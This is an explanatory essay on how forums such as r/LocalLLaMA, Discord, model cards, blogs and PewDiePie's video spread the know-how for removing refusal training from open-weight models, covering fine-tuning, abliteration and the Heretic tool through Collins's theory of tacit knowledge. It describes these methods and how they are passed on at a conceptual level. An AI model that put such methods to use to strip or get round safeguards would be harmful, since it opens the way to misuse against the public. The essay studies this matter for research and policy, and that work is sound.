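# How forums, tutorials and videos spread the know-how for removing AI safeguards

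## Open-weight models, refusals and unwritten skill

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download, run and alter. Developers usually train these models to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon, before releasing them. "Safeguards" here means this trained refusal behaviour. Some users have learnt to weaken it, and they publish the altered models and accounts of how they made them. People commonly call a model that no longer refuses "uncensored", but writers define the term differently, so any count of such models depends on the definition used.

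The accounts circulate on forums, chat servers, blogs, model pages and video channels. Readers' existing skill partly determines what they can do with them. Sociologists and philosophers of science studied this problem long before language models existed, and their vocabulary mostly fits this case.

### Weights, refusals and filters

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each weight is a number that gives the strength of one connection. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI risks with contributions from over 100 experts, divides the making of a model into stages, including pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the developer exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes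 weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the same weights, with less computing, so that the model behaves as the developer wants.

Refusals come from post-training. The developer may continue training the model on sample requests paired with the desired replies, some of which are refusals. Another common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training adjusts the weights to favour the kind of answer that raters prefer. The Second Key Update to the survey's earlier edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also describes adversarial training, in which developers invent attacks that draw harmful answers out of the model, then train it to refuse those as well.

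Refusal training does not remove knowledge from a model. A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out by filtering the pre-training data, but refusal training works on a model that may already have it. Refusal is a learned tendency, stored in the same numbers, called weights, as the model's grammar and chemistry. Anyone with a copy of the weights can change them, and the developer cannot prevent this and may never learn of it. The developer also cannot recall weights after release, as Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 survey, or make anyone adopt a corrected version.

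A hosted service can have safeguards outside the model. The 2026 survey separates a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and other components. A filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs is part of the system and runs on computers the provider controls, as does any monitoring of how people use the service. Customers only send and receive text, but they can still word a request so that it slips through. In results that developers reported for models released up to July 2025, attackers who had ten tries at a prompt injection, an input designed to get around safeguards, succeeded about half the time, according to Bengio and colleagues in the 2025 update. Such a trick doesn't change the model or the filter, and the provider can respond to it for every user at once. The provider's filter and monitoring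 don't cover a downloaded model that someone runs at home.

Methods for removing refusals from a model's weights are of two broad kinds. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which can make refusals rare. Direct editing, which its community calls abliteration, uses calculation instead of further training to change the weights and weaken the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal.

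Bengio and colleagues remark in the 2026 survey that many users "will not have the skill or incentive" to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. They cite no study for the remark, and they don't separate skill from incentive. Of the two, only a lack of skill might stop someone who wants to remove safeguards, provided that the skill is hard to acquire. The 2025 update makes a similar assumption when it says that people with the technical skill to fine-tune a model can often reverse defences that suppress harmful concepts inside it. Neither document discusses what the skill consists of or how people acquire it.

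### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that its holder cannot fully write down and that others usually gain by practice or personal contact. Its opposite, codified knowledge, is knowledge in text, video or software that people can use without its author. The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins with cycling and swimming. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but cannot explain how, and may even have an entirely wrong theory of it. Polanyi argues that we attend to the performance as a whole while relying on many small movements, which we notice only through what they contribute. If we turn our full attention to the movements, the performance breaks down.

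He extended the point from physical skills to judgement. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to students until they have learnt to apply it at the bedside. A taxonomist may need years of practice to classify new insects with confidence.

People teach such skills all the time, but Polanyi argued that a teacher's instructions work only as far as the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher was unable to tell. On this view every tutorial, including one on altering a language model, leaves a gap for the reader to fill. The size of the gap varies, as does the reader's ability to fill it.

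The sociologist Harry Collins studied such a gap in working laboratories. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the spread of the transversely excited atmospheric laser, or TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced early in 1970. It worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had run a gas laser much above half that pressure. The equipment was fairly cheap, at roughly £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed their members at length. He could judge whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge by whether its laser worked.

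Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using internal reports as well as journal articles. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a place with a working laser, or had taken in someone from one. Often a single visit was not enough, and the group telephoned again after going home and failing.

Part of the trouble was secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contained enough to prove the achievement "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Rival British universities would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing. But much of the trouble arose because the source laboratories did not know which details mattered. The success of one laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that everyone had thought insignificant, and a Canadian physicist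 spotted this only because of previous experience. For another design, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. That precision was unnecessary, and one laboratory found it impossible to achieve. Another filed the shape roughly from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

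Collins did not rule out that a laboratory might one day build the laser from publications, and he pointed out that the early articles served mainly to claim priority. A later article gave much more detail, including scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. When Collins wrote, an American university group had begun to build from it, but had first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins also reported that no scientist whose informant was a "middle man" succeeded.

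That may not hold for software. If it did, a video by someone who merely retells another person's method would be worth little. Two lasers built from the same drawing differ in ways that nobody has recorded, and one British group made what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. But a copied program or file of weights is identical to the original, whoever passes it on. The computer that runs it may still differ, so the problem is smaller but not entirely gone.

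### What resists writing and what nobody has written

Collins later decided that his early work had confused several kinds of tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his 2010 book on the subject, he separates three. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid only because somebody is keeping it secret or does not realise that the learner needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from taking part in the life of a group. He holds that people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but that nobody can at present foresee how to spell out the collective kind. In his example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the baking, but judging whether the finished loaf is acceptable depends on standards that a community shares.

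He now says that much of what the laser builders knew was relational. The 1974 study therefore showed only that their skill had not yet been written down, though people sometimes take it as proof that technical skill cannot be.

Bodily skill hardly matters for removing safeguards. People disagree about how much of the skill is relational, so that anyone with enough patience could write it out, and how much is judgement like a baker's. Watching learners does not easily settle the question. As Collins observes, relational knowledge looks and feels like the other kinds until someone makes it explicit, because the learner still has to find someone who knows. A newcomer who asks for help on a chat server may lack a skill that is hard to write down, or may have followed a guide that left out a sentence.

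*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) lists four ways a difficult procedure can become routine. Its case is a measurement of how slowly the ringing of a sapphire crystal dies away. Physicists in Moscow had reported very high values for about 20 years before a group in Glasgow matched them in the summer of 1999, after visits in both directions. First, contact between people can bring out what one side had not thought to mention. Second, the science can improve, so that practitioners can name what they used to do without noticing. Third, habits that nobody can state can spread by contact until a whole community has them. Fourth, someone can package the procedure in a mechanical or "turnkey" form, so that users no longer need the tacit knowledge. Free software such as Heretic, which has automated refusal removal since November 2025, is an attempt at this kind of packaging.

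Philosophers disagree about what such packaging does to knowledge. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle: to correct a lean of angle α at speed *v*, steer towards the lean along a curve whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/α. No one rides by using this formula. Collins remarked that a robot with fast enough reactions might, and concluded that this part of cycling is less tacit than it seemed. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of his 2010 book, objects that what a robot can do doesn't change what a human cyclist knows, and that Collins described the task when he meant to describe the knowledge. The objection seems right about the cyclist. Applied to software, it means that a tool can replace a skill without teaching it, and that its user may have little knowledge to rely on when the tool fails.

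### Four tasks under one name

Removing safeguards involves at least four tasks: altering the model, keeping it useful, checking the result, and running it. Different people may carry them out, and each task requires different knowledge, so a guide that makes one easier may leave the others as hard as before.

Altering a model means changing its weights so that it refuses less often. Most people mean this when they speak of removing safeguards. Much of the knowledge needed to do this looks relational, meaning that people could write it down. If an author can state the steps in order, readers can follow them from a text or run a program that performs them.

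Keeping the model useful is a separate problem, because refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model has learnt, so a change meant for one behaviour can disturb others. In research unrelated to refusal removal, which Bengio and colleagues report in the 2025 update, models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code went on to give malicious advice on entirely different topics. A producer, meaning someone who alters a model to remove its refusals and publishes the result, therefore has to find a change large enough to stop the refusals but small enough to preserve the model's other abilities.

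Checking the result means finding out whether the alteration worked and whether it made the model worse in other ways. The usual measure is the compliance rate, the share of test requests that a model answers rather than refuses. This rate is easy to compute, but a model can answer every request badly, and a person who does not know the subject may be unable to tell. The laser builders had an easier task, because they only had to check whether their laser produced a beam. Checking an altered model takes judgement, more like the baker's assessment of a loaf. Professional evaluators face a similar difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap" in the 2026 survey: tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system proves in practice.

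Running the model means getting it to work on a particular machine. This takes the same knowledge for any open-weight model, whether it refuses or not, so a beginner can learn it from material that never mentions safeguards. Hardware is often the main obstacle, and quantisation reduces it by storing the weights at lower precision. Someone who downloads a finished uncensored model, perhaps one that a redistributor has already repackaged in a smaller format, only has to run it. Similarly, when firms began to sell the TEA laser, the one British laboratory that Collins recorded as a buyer bought its laser after failing to build one.

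## How forums, chat servers, model cards and videos pass on know-how

People who alter language models can get help from forums, chat servers, blogs, model pages and videos, without having to visit or telephone anyone as Collins's laser builders did. Each source carries a different mix of explanations, working settings, fixes for errors and opinions about which models are good. The sources also differ in who answers questions, how soon the answers go out of date, and how much researchers can see.

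### Forums

r/LocalLLaMA is a section of the discussion site Reddit for people who run and adapt open-weight models on their own computers. It takes its name from Meta's LLaMA models, but members discuss any model they can run locally. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written there between 10 March 2023 and 30 January 2025. They had too much text to read, so they used topic modelling, in which software groups posts on similar subjects. They chose 23 of the resulting 56 topics and picked out the posts with the most comments. This left 55 posts about what openness means and why people adopt open models, and 79 about how members develop them. One researcher then labelled the comments by theme and discussed the labels with the rest of the team.

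The paper gives two sizes for this sample, 134 posts with 2,270 comments and 124 posts with 14,813 comments, and does not reconcile them. Lee and colleagues left out posts about operating-system trouble and particular consumer hardware, and they favoured busy discussions. A beginner's post about an error message would rarely be included if it drew only two replies, so the study probably understates how much of the forum is troubleshooting.

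Members preferred open models for reasons including privacy, reliability, cheap experiments and freedom from safety filters they found "paternalistic". Some used uncensored models for horror stories or erotic role-play. Members also complained that open models were hard to learn to use, and that the software was scattered across many code repositories and complicated to install.

Lee and colleagues found that adaptation usually began with something useful but unfinished, which other members built on without anyone planning or directing the work. In one case, a member published a fine-tuned model and described the training method, but lacked the resources to train larger versions. Commenters asked for other sizes, and several members donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and shared them in quantised formats. In another case, someone measured how much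 different kinds of quantisation harmed a model, and others added their own test results.

The labels also roughly show how members ask for and receive help. In the discussions of development, 100 comments asked a poster for more detail about what they had shared, 23 asked for tutorials, and 19 asked whether a model would fit on the writer's computer or how fast it would run. One tutorial request was for a step-by-step guide to installing an uncensored model. Seventy-three comments supplied details that someone had requested, 63 pointed to code or other projects, and 44 explained a technical point. The study does not match questions with answers, so it cannot show how many people got the help they wanted.

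Much of this looks like Collins's relational knowledge. An author leaves something out, a reader asks about it, and the author or another member answers. The reply stays on the forum for later readers to find, whereas a telephone call between two laboratories helped only those two.

Members also often gave opinions on quality. In 101 comments, they shared personal experience, such as which small model had done best in their own tests. They challenged impressive benchmark results when a model failed on their own tasks. A reader learns little from any single such comment, but may pick up from many of them something like the shared standards by which Collins's bakers judge a loaf.

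It is hard to tell how expert the people answering are. Of the 5,647 users in the sample, at least half wrote only one comment, while a small core wrote far more. Some developers of the tools take part, including one who works on a popular program for running models. But about 99% of the forum's users had no "flair", a label Reddit users can attach to their names, and the study has no other systematic information about who they are.

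Advice on the forum can go out of date quickly. Updates to programs for running models sometimes made older model files unusable. Members complained and then backed a new file format that was expected to be more stable. Settings from an old thread may fail even if they were correct when someone posted them. An explanation of why a method works should last longer. The study's data end ten months before Heretic was released, so they don't cover its effect on the discussion.

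Lee and colleagues do not report what share of the forum concerns removing refusals. Their nearest category is "Censorship", with 34 comments, compared with 314 under "Open Source" and 284 under "Tinkerability". All 34 are opinions. In 26, the commenter says models should not be censored, and in the other 8, that uncensored models represent people more accurately. Two of the 79 posts on development have titles announcing an uncensored model. These counts cannot be used to estimate a share, because the researchers did not choose the posts at random, but they do suggest that refusal removal was a small part of the forum. Most of the discussion was about running, shrinking, testing and building on models, which is equally useful to someone whose model no longer refuses.

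Researchers can obtain Reddit's public discussions in bulk, but criminal forums are harder to survey. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed three of them in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* and identified 32 listings related to uncensored models. They report that experienced users gave newcomers detailed instructions, scripts and tools for building their own versions of the malicious chatbots that other criminals sell. Experienced users also help beginners on r/LocalLLaMA, but for a different purpose. Thirty-two listings are too few to show how common such teaching is on criminal forums.

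### Chat servers

Discord is a chat platform divided into communities called servers, which people join through invitation links. Researchers have to find these servers before they can study them. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of prompts used to get around chatbots' safeguards, relied on a public directory of servers. The study did not cover altered weights, but anyone studying refusal removal on Discord would also have to find the relevant servers. A directory presumably favours servers that welcome strangers, so this method would miss most private groups.

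There is little direct evidence of what people teach each other on chat servers about altering models, so the points here are inferred from how the platform works, and a study of actual conversations might find something else. Live chat is well suited to fixing errors, because a beginner can post an error message, try the first suggestion and come back a minute later. This is closer than a forum thread to what the laser builders did when they went home, failed and telephoned again. Answers may also be more current, since someone writes them afresh each time. But people outside the server cannot find them with a search engine, and members may have to answer the same question repeatedly.

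Some exchanges also move out of public forums. In the r/LocalLLaMA study, one member offered a project the use of several machines and asked anyone interested to reply by private message. Lee and colleagues could read the offer but not any private replies. Nobody seems to have counted the Discord servers where people discuss removing refusals, so it is unknown whether most of the teaching happens in public.

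People can also use uncensored models on chat platforms without learning anything about them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models and the applications that use them, found 110 applications that refer to Telegram, another chat platform. Automated accounts there let non-technical users message an uncensored model as they would any other contact, without knowing how to set up such an account themselves.

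### Blog posts and notebooks

A blog post has room to explain a method from the beginning. Its author can add a notebook, which combines text with code that readers can run one step at a time. The text explains the reasons behind the code, which includes settings that worked for the author.

Notebooks avoid one problem of the early laser articles, which left out details because their authors didn't know they mattered. Any setting the code needs to run has to be in the notebook, whether or not the author thought it worth mentioning. But the notebook doesn't have to explain the choice, and readers may need that explanation when they try a different model, even if they could repeat the author's example without it.

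Readers with questions about a post ask its author or a forum where someone has shared it. In the r/LocalLLaMA discussions, 22 comments shared blog posts, notebooks or documentation. Of the 79 posts on development, six linked to a blog post and only one to a notebook, while links to code repositories and model pages were much more common. These figures cover every kind of work on models. They also come from busy forum threads, so they miss people who find tutorials elsewhere, such as through a search engine.

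The code in a notebook probably goes stale sooner than the text around it, because it depends on other people's software and an update can break it, as happened with the model files on r/LocalLLaMA. Blog posts are public but scattered over many websites, with no central list for researchers to search. Scripts are easier to find when people put them on the big hosting platforms. Lin and colleagues found scripts there for making uncensored models, and concluded that the barrier to making such models for malicious purposes is "alarmingly low". The scripts show that people had automated the work, but not how often strangers get them to run.

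### Model cards

Most open-weight models, altered or not, are available from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. Each model's page has a description called a model card. A full card for an altered model lists the original model, the method used to change it and the training data. A skilled reader might be able to repeat the work from this information.

Many cards contain much less. Lin and colleagues found that the information was often incomplete. One card they cite did not mention whether the model had any safeguards, but it did name a training dataset known to contain harmful material. They traced uncensored models by reasoning that a model probably lacks safeguards if it descends from another uncensored model or was trained on a dataset like this. Their software mapped 17,104 models and classed 11,598 as uncensored. They tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored.

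But their definition covers any model without proper safeguards, including some that never had them. The most popular model in their count, with over 19 million downloads, had no moderation when its developer released it.

Cards are also a poor guide to how a model behaves. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) tested community developers' models from Hugging Face, without full information about their training. One uncensored model produced toxic text in 10% of cases, while another, altered with a similar aim, did so in 0.8%. Readers can therefore learn little from the label "uncensored" about what a model will produce. The figures don't show which alteration worked better, because the two started from different original models and toxicity is not the same as a compliance rate. Quantised versions have a similar problem, as members of r/LocalLLaMA often shared them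 without any standard test of how much quality had been lost.

Readers can ask the producer questions on the model's discussion page, where some redistributors also take requests for models to repackage. A model card goes out of date more slowly than a tutorial because it describes a file that doesn't change. People usually stop reading a card when they move on to a newer model.

Researchers find model pages easier to count than the other channels, although the counts need careful interpretation. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), a paper on defending models against unwanted training, reports that searching Hugging Face on 19 February 2024 returned 267 results for "uncensored", 43 models for "toxic", 29 for "NSFW", and 21 each for "lewd" and "evil". The paper calls the search non-exhaustive and did not test all the models.

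A later and larger search suggests how misleading such numbers can be. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for several dozen terms in English, Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. A language model kept 12,360 of the 17,727 candidates, so about 30% were false alarms. Most of those it kept were compressed copies of other people's altered models. The 267 results may also include false alarms and copies, and may miss altered models whose pages never use the search term. They show that uncensored models were already easy to find in early 2024, but not how many distinct ones existed.

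### Between researchers and hobbyists

In at least one case, hobbyists seem to have known how to remove refusals before researchers published the method. Academic papers showing that fine-tuning could undo safety training began to appear in late 2023. One reported that training on apparently harmless examples could weaken a model's refusals. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* describes uncensored models whose producers had done something similar, and says that the community knew of this type of attack "well before" the academic work.

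The paper gives little evidence for the order. Its search was done some months after the academic result, and it gives no publication dates for the models it describes. Still, the claim is plausible, because a hobbyist who wants a model to stop refusing can try things until one works and has no need to write a paper about it.

Abliteration went from researchers to hobbyists. Lin and colleagues explain that it relies on a finding published in June 2024 by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who traced refusals to a single pattern in a model's internal activity. Lin and colleagues don't date the step from research to community practice, so the time between the finding and the first public tutorial is uncertain, though it was probably short. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, which appeared in October 2024, tested a community model that carried the method's name, so a finished model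 existed within about four months of the refusal paper. But researchers often share results before a paper comes out, and the model is evidence only that its maker could apply the finding, not that a beginner could follow a guide to it.

Forums help with this kind of transfer. In the r/LocalLLaMA sample, 13 comments shared research papers. One commenter pointed the developer of a training tool to a section of a paper on quantisation that described a way to save memory. Readers like this do part of the work of a tutorial by picking out the relevant passage for someone who can turn it into software. But one member, who worked as a researcher, complained that no paper since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had been fully replicable, which is surely an exaggeration.

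In the last step, the know-how moves from tutorials into programs. 10a Labs reports that before November 2025 a producer needed a working knowledge of a model's internals, and that a program called Heretic reduced the work to a single command. Someone can now pass on the ability to remove refusals by naming such a program.

### PewDiePie's video

Felix Kjellberg, a Swedish YouTuber known as PewDiePie, became known for videos about computer games and has about 110 million subscribers. According to NDTV Sports' *What Is Odysseus?*, he had spent months showing viewers how he built systems to run open models on his own hardware. In May 2026 he released Odysseus, a free program that lets people use AI models from their own computers. In early October he presented Ajax, an "uncensored" model for use with it.

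Ajax is a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. With nine billion parameters, it is small enough to run on a home computer. Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* reports that Kjellberg removed its refusals with Heretic. Viewers learn that free software can do this. They also learn the basic principle, which is to find requests that the model refuses, trace the refusal inside the model, and take it out. Kjellberg warns that removing too much can cause "brain damage", so viewers also hear, in simple form, that a producer has to keep the model useful.

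Heretic changes the model's weights, so neither Kjellberg nor his viewers need to know how to do it themselves. The video also gives viewers a rough outline of the work, because Kjellberg said he would train the model for two more days, run the removal step again, quantise the result and test it. A viewer who had never heard of quantisation would then know to look it up.

Viewers learn less about how to judge the result. As of 2 October, Ajax was not yet available to download and had no final model card or public benchmarks, according to Free Press Journal's *PewDiePie Says OpenAI Banned Him Twice While He Built Ajax*, so viewers could not check whether the alteration had worked or had made the model worse. Kjellberg said that he drew the line at harm to oneself or others and, on his lawyer's advice, that Ajax was "not designed to provide dangerous actionable instructions". Tom's Hardware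 found it unclear where the real limits lay. Neither outlet explains how he kept such a limit in a model whose refusals he had removed, and a viewer could easily copy the removal without the limit.

The headlines were mostly about Kjellberg's statement that OpenAI had banned him twice while he was making Ajax. He said at least one ban was for distillation, which means using one model's output to train another. OpenAI had given no official explanation, and nothing in his account links the bans to the removal of refusals.

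Kjellberg is what Collins called a middle man, since he passes on a method that other people invented and automated. That matters less than it did with lasers, because his viewers can get the same program he used and ask questions on a forum, though he can hardly reply to millions of them himself. The video's details will also become outdated. One reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article called Ajax old news because its underlying model was several generations behind. The program's name should remain useful for as long as someone maintains the program.

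It is unclear how many viewers act on what they learn. Kjellberg asked his fans to donate training data and says that nobody sent any, whereas members of r/LocalLLaMA gave computing power to a project that interested them. Donating data differs from running a program at home, so this is weak evidence that viewers only watch. Nobody seems to have counted the YouTube videos about removing refusals. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face and GitHub, and Lee and colleagues studied a single forum, so someone who learnt of Heretic from a video would appear in their data only after publishing a model or posting on that forum.

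## Four views of what the guides do

In a video, PewDiePie told a very large audience that free software can remove a model's refusals. People who build, sell or study AI disagree about how much difference such guides make. Some think ordinary users can now do a specialist's job. Others think most people still lack the skill. A third group thinks skill hardly matters when people can download a model with its refusals already removed. A fourth group is concerned more with rights than ability, and thinks people should be free to share this knowledge whoever ends up using it.

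### The skill barrier has fallen

Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, puts this view most bluntly. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, he says that removing refusals used to be a job for a data scientist, a senior employee at a leading AI laboratory. He says anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. Kawin Ethayarajh, an assistant professor of applied AI at the University of Chicago's business school, was more cautious in remarks to the Financial Times, which Futurism repeats. Ethayarajh said the work might once have taken "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for the average person.

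An informed person knows what to do, and a persistent one carries on after several failures. Heretic reduces the need for both knowledge and persistence, because it automatically tries many alterations and looks for one that reduces refusals without doing much damage to the model. If Schwartz and Ethayarajh are right, any older estimate of who can remove safeguards is out of date, because it assumed that a person had to supply the knowledge and patience.

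The Financial Times and Alice tried the software together and published the results on 25 May 2026, according to an alert from the law firm Akerman. Futurism reports that they stripped the safeguards from one of Meta's models in less than ten minutes. A month earlier, members of the US House of Representatives had watched a demonstration of altered models hosted by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that has support from the Department of Homeland Security. Andy Ogles, a Republican who spoke about it afterwards, was frightened by how easily people could get such software on what he called a kind of black market. WYSU points out that people actually get it from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. This makes the software easier to get than Ogles suggested, since a buyer on a black market has to find a seller.

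Schwartz's claim needs checking because Alice sells AI security and has tested models for their developers, so it may gain customers when people worry about unsafe models. Ethayarajh agrees with him about the direction of change, but neither cites a test of ordinary users. The journalists had help from a security firm, so finishing in ten minutes shows that the program is fast, but not that a beginner could use it alone. A $400 laptop is also plausible only for small models, because large ones need more memory than a cheap computer has.

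Schwartz probably exaggerates how high the barrier used to be, too. In the New York Times report *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech*, Thompson (2023) describes independent programmers and volunteers who used methods researchers had already published to make chatbots with few or no safeguards, for little or no money. One of them, Eric Hartford, began work on an uncensored model after Microsoft laid him off. Hartford was a professional software engineer, so his success is weak evidence of what beginners could do, but he did not need a senior post at a leading laboratory.

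The main objection to this view is that someone who can now alter a model may still be unable to check it. Schwartz could answer that a user with a single purpose can ask the model for what they want and see whether it helps. That test works for a horror story, which the user can judge, but much less well for a technical subject.

### Skill still limits most people

Bengio and colleagues express a version of this view in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, where they write that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. The existence of Heretic does not refute this, because most people have never used a code repository or typed a command into a computer, and a step that takes a programmer two minutes can stop someone who doesn't understand the error message.

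The study of tacit knowledge gives a deeper reason for doubt. Collins does not seem to have written about refusal removal, but he would presumably expect a written guide to fall short, as the written sources on the TEA laser did. A guide that worked for its author may fail on a reader's newer model or different computer. An experienced reader may recognise the fault, but a beginner cannot tell whether it lies in the model, the program or the computer, and so does not know what to ask.

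Packaging the procedure as software shifts this difficulty to whoever maintains the program. The program works until someone runs it on a model that its developer did not foresee, and then somebody with the original skill has to repair it. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who died in November 2026, had that skill. He had studied mathematics at Heidelberg, according to HeadTopics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*, a summary of a German news report. On this view, Heretic concentrated the skill in Weidmann and a few others, and everyone else relied on them.

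But a beginner who gets stuck can ask for help, and the answer may be very short. WYSU describes a discussion that Alice's researchers found on a cybercrime forum, where someone wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls and another user recommended Heretic. The person asking may have known nothing about weights and learnt only the name of a program. Whether they got it to work is unknown. Someone who shares Collins's view would expect the difficulties to start at that point, while Schwartz would presumably expect very few.

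A more serious objection is that "most people" may be the wrong group to count. Safeguards matter chiefly for the few who want to do harm, and those people have more reason than a curious user to keep trying. A barrier could stop 99 people out of 100 and still fail to stop the one who intends harm. But people who want to do harm aren't necessarily good with computers, so a modest barrier might make an impulsive person give up even if it would barely delay an organised group.

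### Finished models matter more than guides

This view seems to have no prominent advocate, but it follows easily from the way software spreads. One producer's upload can serve everyone, and people can download it without learning how to alter a model, just as they can use a web browser without knowing how to write one. Futurism reports that, by Weidmann's own count, people had downloaded models made with Heretic several thousand times for every model produced by May 2026.

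If this is right, Schwartz and the researchers who study tacit knowledge are arguing about a small group. Even if nine in ten people who try to follow a guide fail, the remaining tenth could supply every user, and a single excellent producer might be enough. The difficulty of following a guide then protects nobody, since an easier guide would only add producers whom users do not need.

The chief difficulty is that the supply of uncensored models needs renewing, because developers keep releasing better models and somebody has to alter each one. Guides and tools affect how many people can do this. If only five could, a hosting site or a government might persuade or force them to stop, but it could hardly do the same with thousands. Weidmann appears to have had something like this in mind, since WYSU reports that he was working to keep Heretic available to the public in case platforms such as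 Hugging Face took down altered models. People who knew how to use the program could then make replacements instead of having to find another source of finished models.

How far finished models replace know-how also depends on what users want. Someone who only wants a model to stop refusing can use a stranger's version, but someone who wants a model with the outlook of a particular church or political party may have to make one. Meeting that second kind of wish was one of Hartford's main reasons for publishing.

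### Sharing the knowledge is legitimate

In a 2023 blog post that Thompson quotes, Hartford wrote, "This is about ownership and control." He argued that a model running on his own computer should answer his questions and not argue with him. He also wanted people to be able to give a model their own values, and wrote that Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and every other interest group each deserve their own model. A group that starts from a model with the developer's refusals still in it has to work around somebody else's values before adding its own. Hartford held users responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are for what they do with a knife, a car or a lighter.

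Open Assistant, a chatbot project with 13,500 volunteers, gives his complaint some support. Its team lead, Andreas Köpf, told Thompson that early tests of the project's safety system showed it blocking some legitimate questions. Even people who wanted a model to refuse harmful requests found it hard to make it refuse only those. The volunteers then split over whether the chatbot should have limits at all.

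In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford explains that he found his human opponents shrill, so he asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to argue against his post and then to defend it. He said that both sides had some validity but that his own argument was stronger and "of course, correct", perhaps half in jest. GPT-4's text is not Hartford's own statement of his position and contains no new evidence, but it sets out the usual objections clearly. These are that a hate group could have its own model on the same principle as a church, that a model complying with every request may still give inaccurate or harmful answers, and that AI, unlike a toaster, can affect a whole society.

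The defence that GPT-4 produced relies on the law, with driving as its example. People can misuse cars, but we let them drive and hold them to account if they break the rules. This example helps the other side at least as much. Drivers in most countries have to pass a test and register their cars, and a car on a public road is easy to see. Nobody monitors a model on a home computer, so the police may learn of a misuse only after the harm, if at all. Holding users responsible is a good principle when a court can find them and they care about being punished.

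Yannic Kilcher, a co-founder of Open Assistant, gave Thompson a different defence. He expected some bad actors to misuse the chatbot but thought the benefits outweighed this. He argued that fake news does harm only when somebody distributes it, and that nobody would care if he kept 10,000 fake articles on his hard drive. This argument is persuasive for propaganda, which needs an audience and usually a platform that can remove it, but it fails for instructions, such as how to make a weapon, because they can enable harm even if only the person who asked reads them.

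Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the worry about uncensored chatbots "completely legitimate". He also asked what solution would suit a society that prizes free speech, but Thompson quotes no answer from him. His remark does little to support or challenge Hartford's right to publish.

Hartford also said that nobody could stop uncensored models, just as nobody could have stopped the printing press or the car. Even if that prediction is true, it does not make publishing a guide right, since people can hasten something bad that would have happened anyway. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reports that the venture capital firm gave him a grant without taking a future share in his work. So a security company has a commercial reason to stress the danger, and an investor has paid for some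 of the work on the other side, but neither fact shows who is right.

Weidmann was concerned about power. He told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable to ask an AI model, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also feared that unrestricted models would be available only to the powerful, which would "lock in power structures forever". His argument holds even if some uses of uncensored models are bad, provided that a company or government with unrestricted AI would gain a lasting advantage over a public without it, and that this would be worse than the misuse that follows when everyone has it. He compared AI to a search engine and regarded criminal use as a consequence of its being a tool.

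In late November 2026, he took the argument further in the message that ended his work on Heretic. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ araçlarındaki sansürü kaldıran Heretic'in geliştiricisi evinde ölü bulundu*, a Turkish news report, says he argued that people will increasingly see the world through AI, so control over the models they use will become a matter of freedom of thought. A Greek report, Newsbomb's *«Η μάχη για την ελευθερία της σκέψης»*, adds that he distinguished this from freedom of expression. The two do differ, because banning a book limits what its author can tell other people, whereas a model's refusal may limit what someone even considers while working out their opinions in conversation with it.

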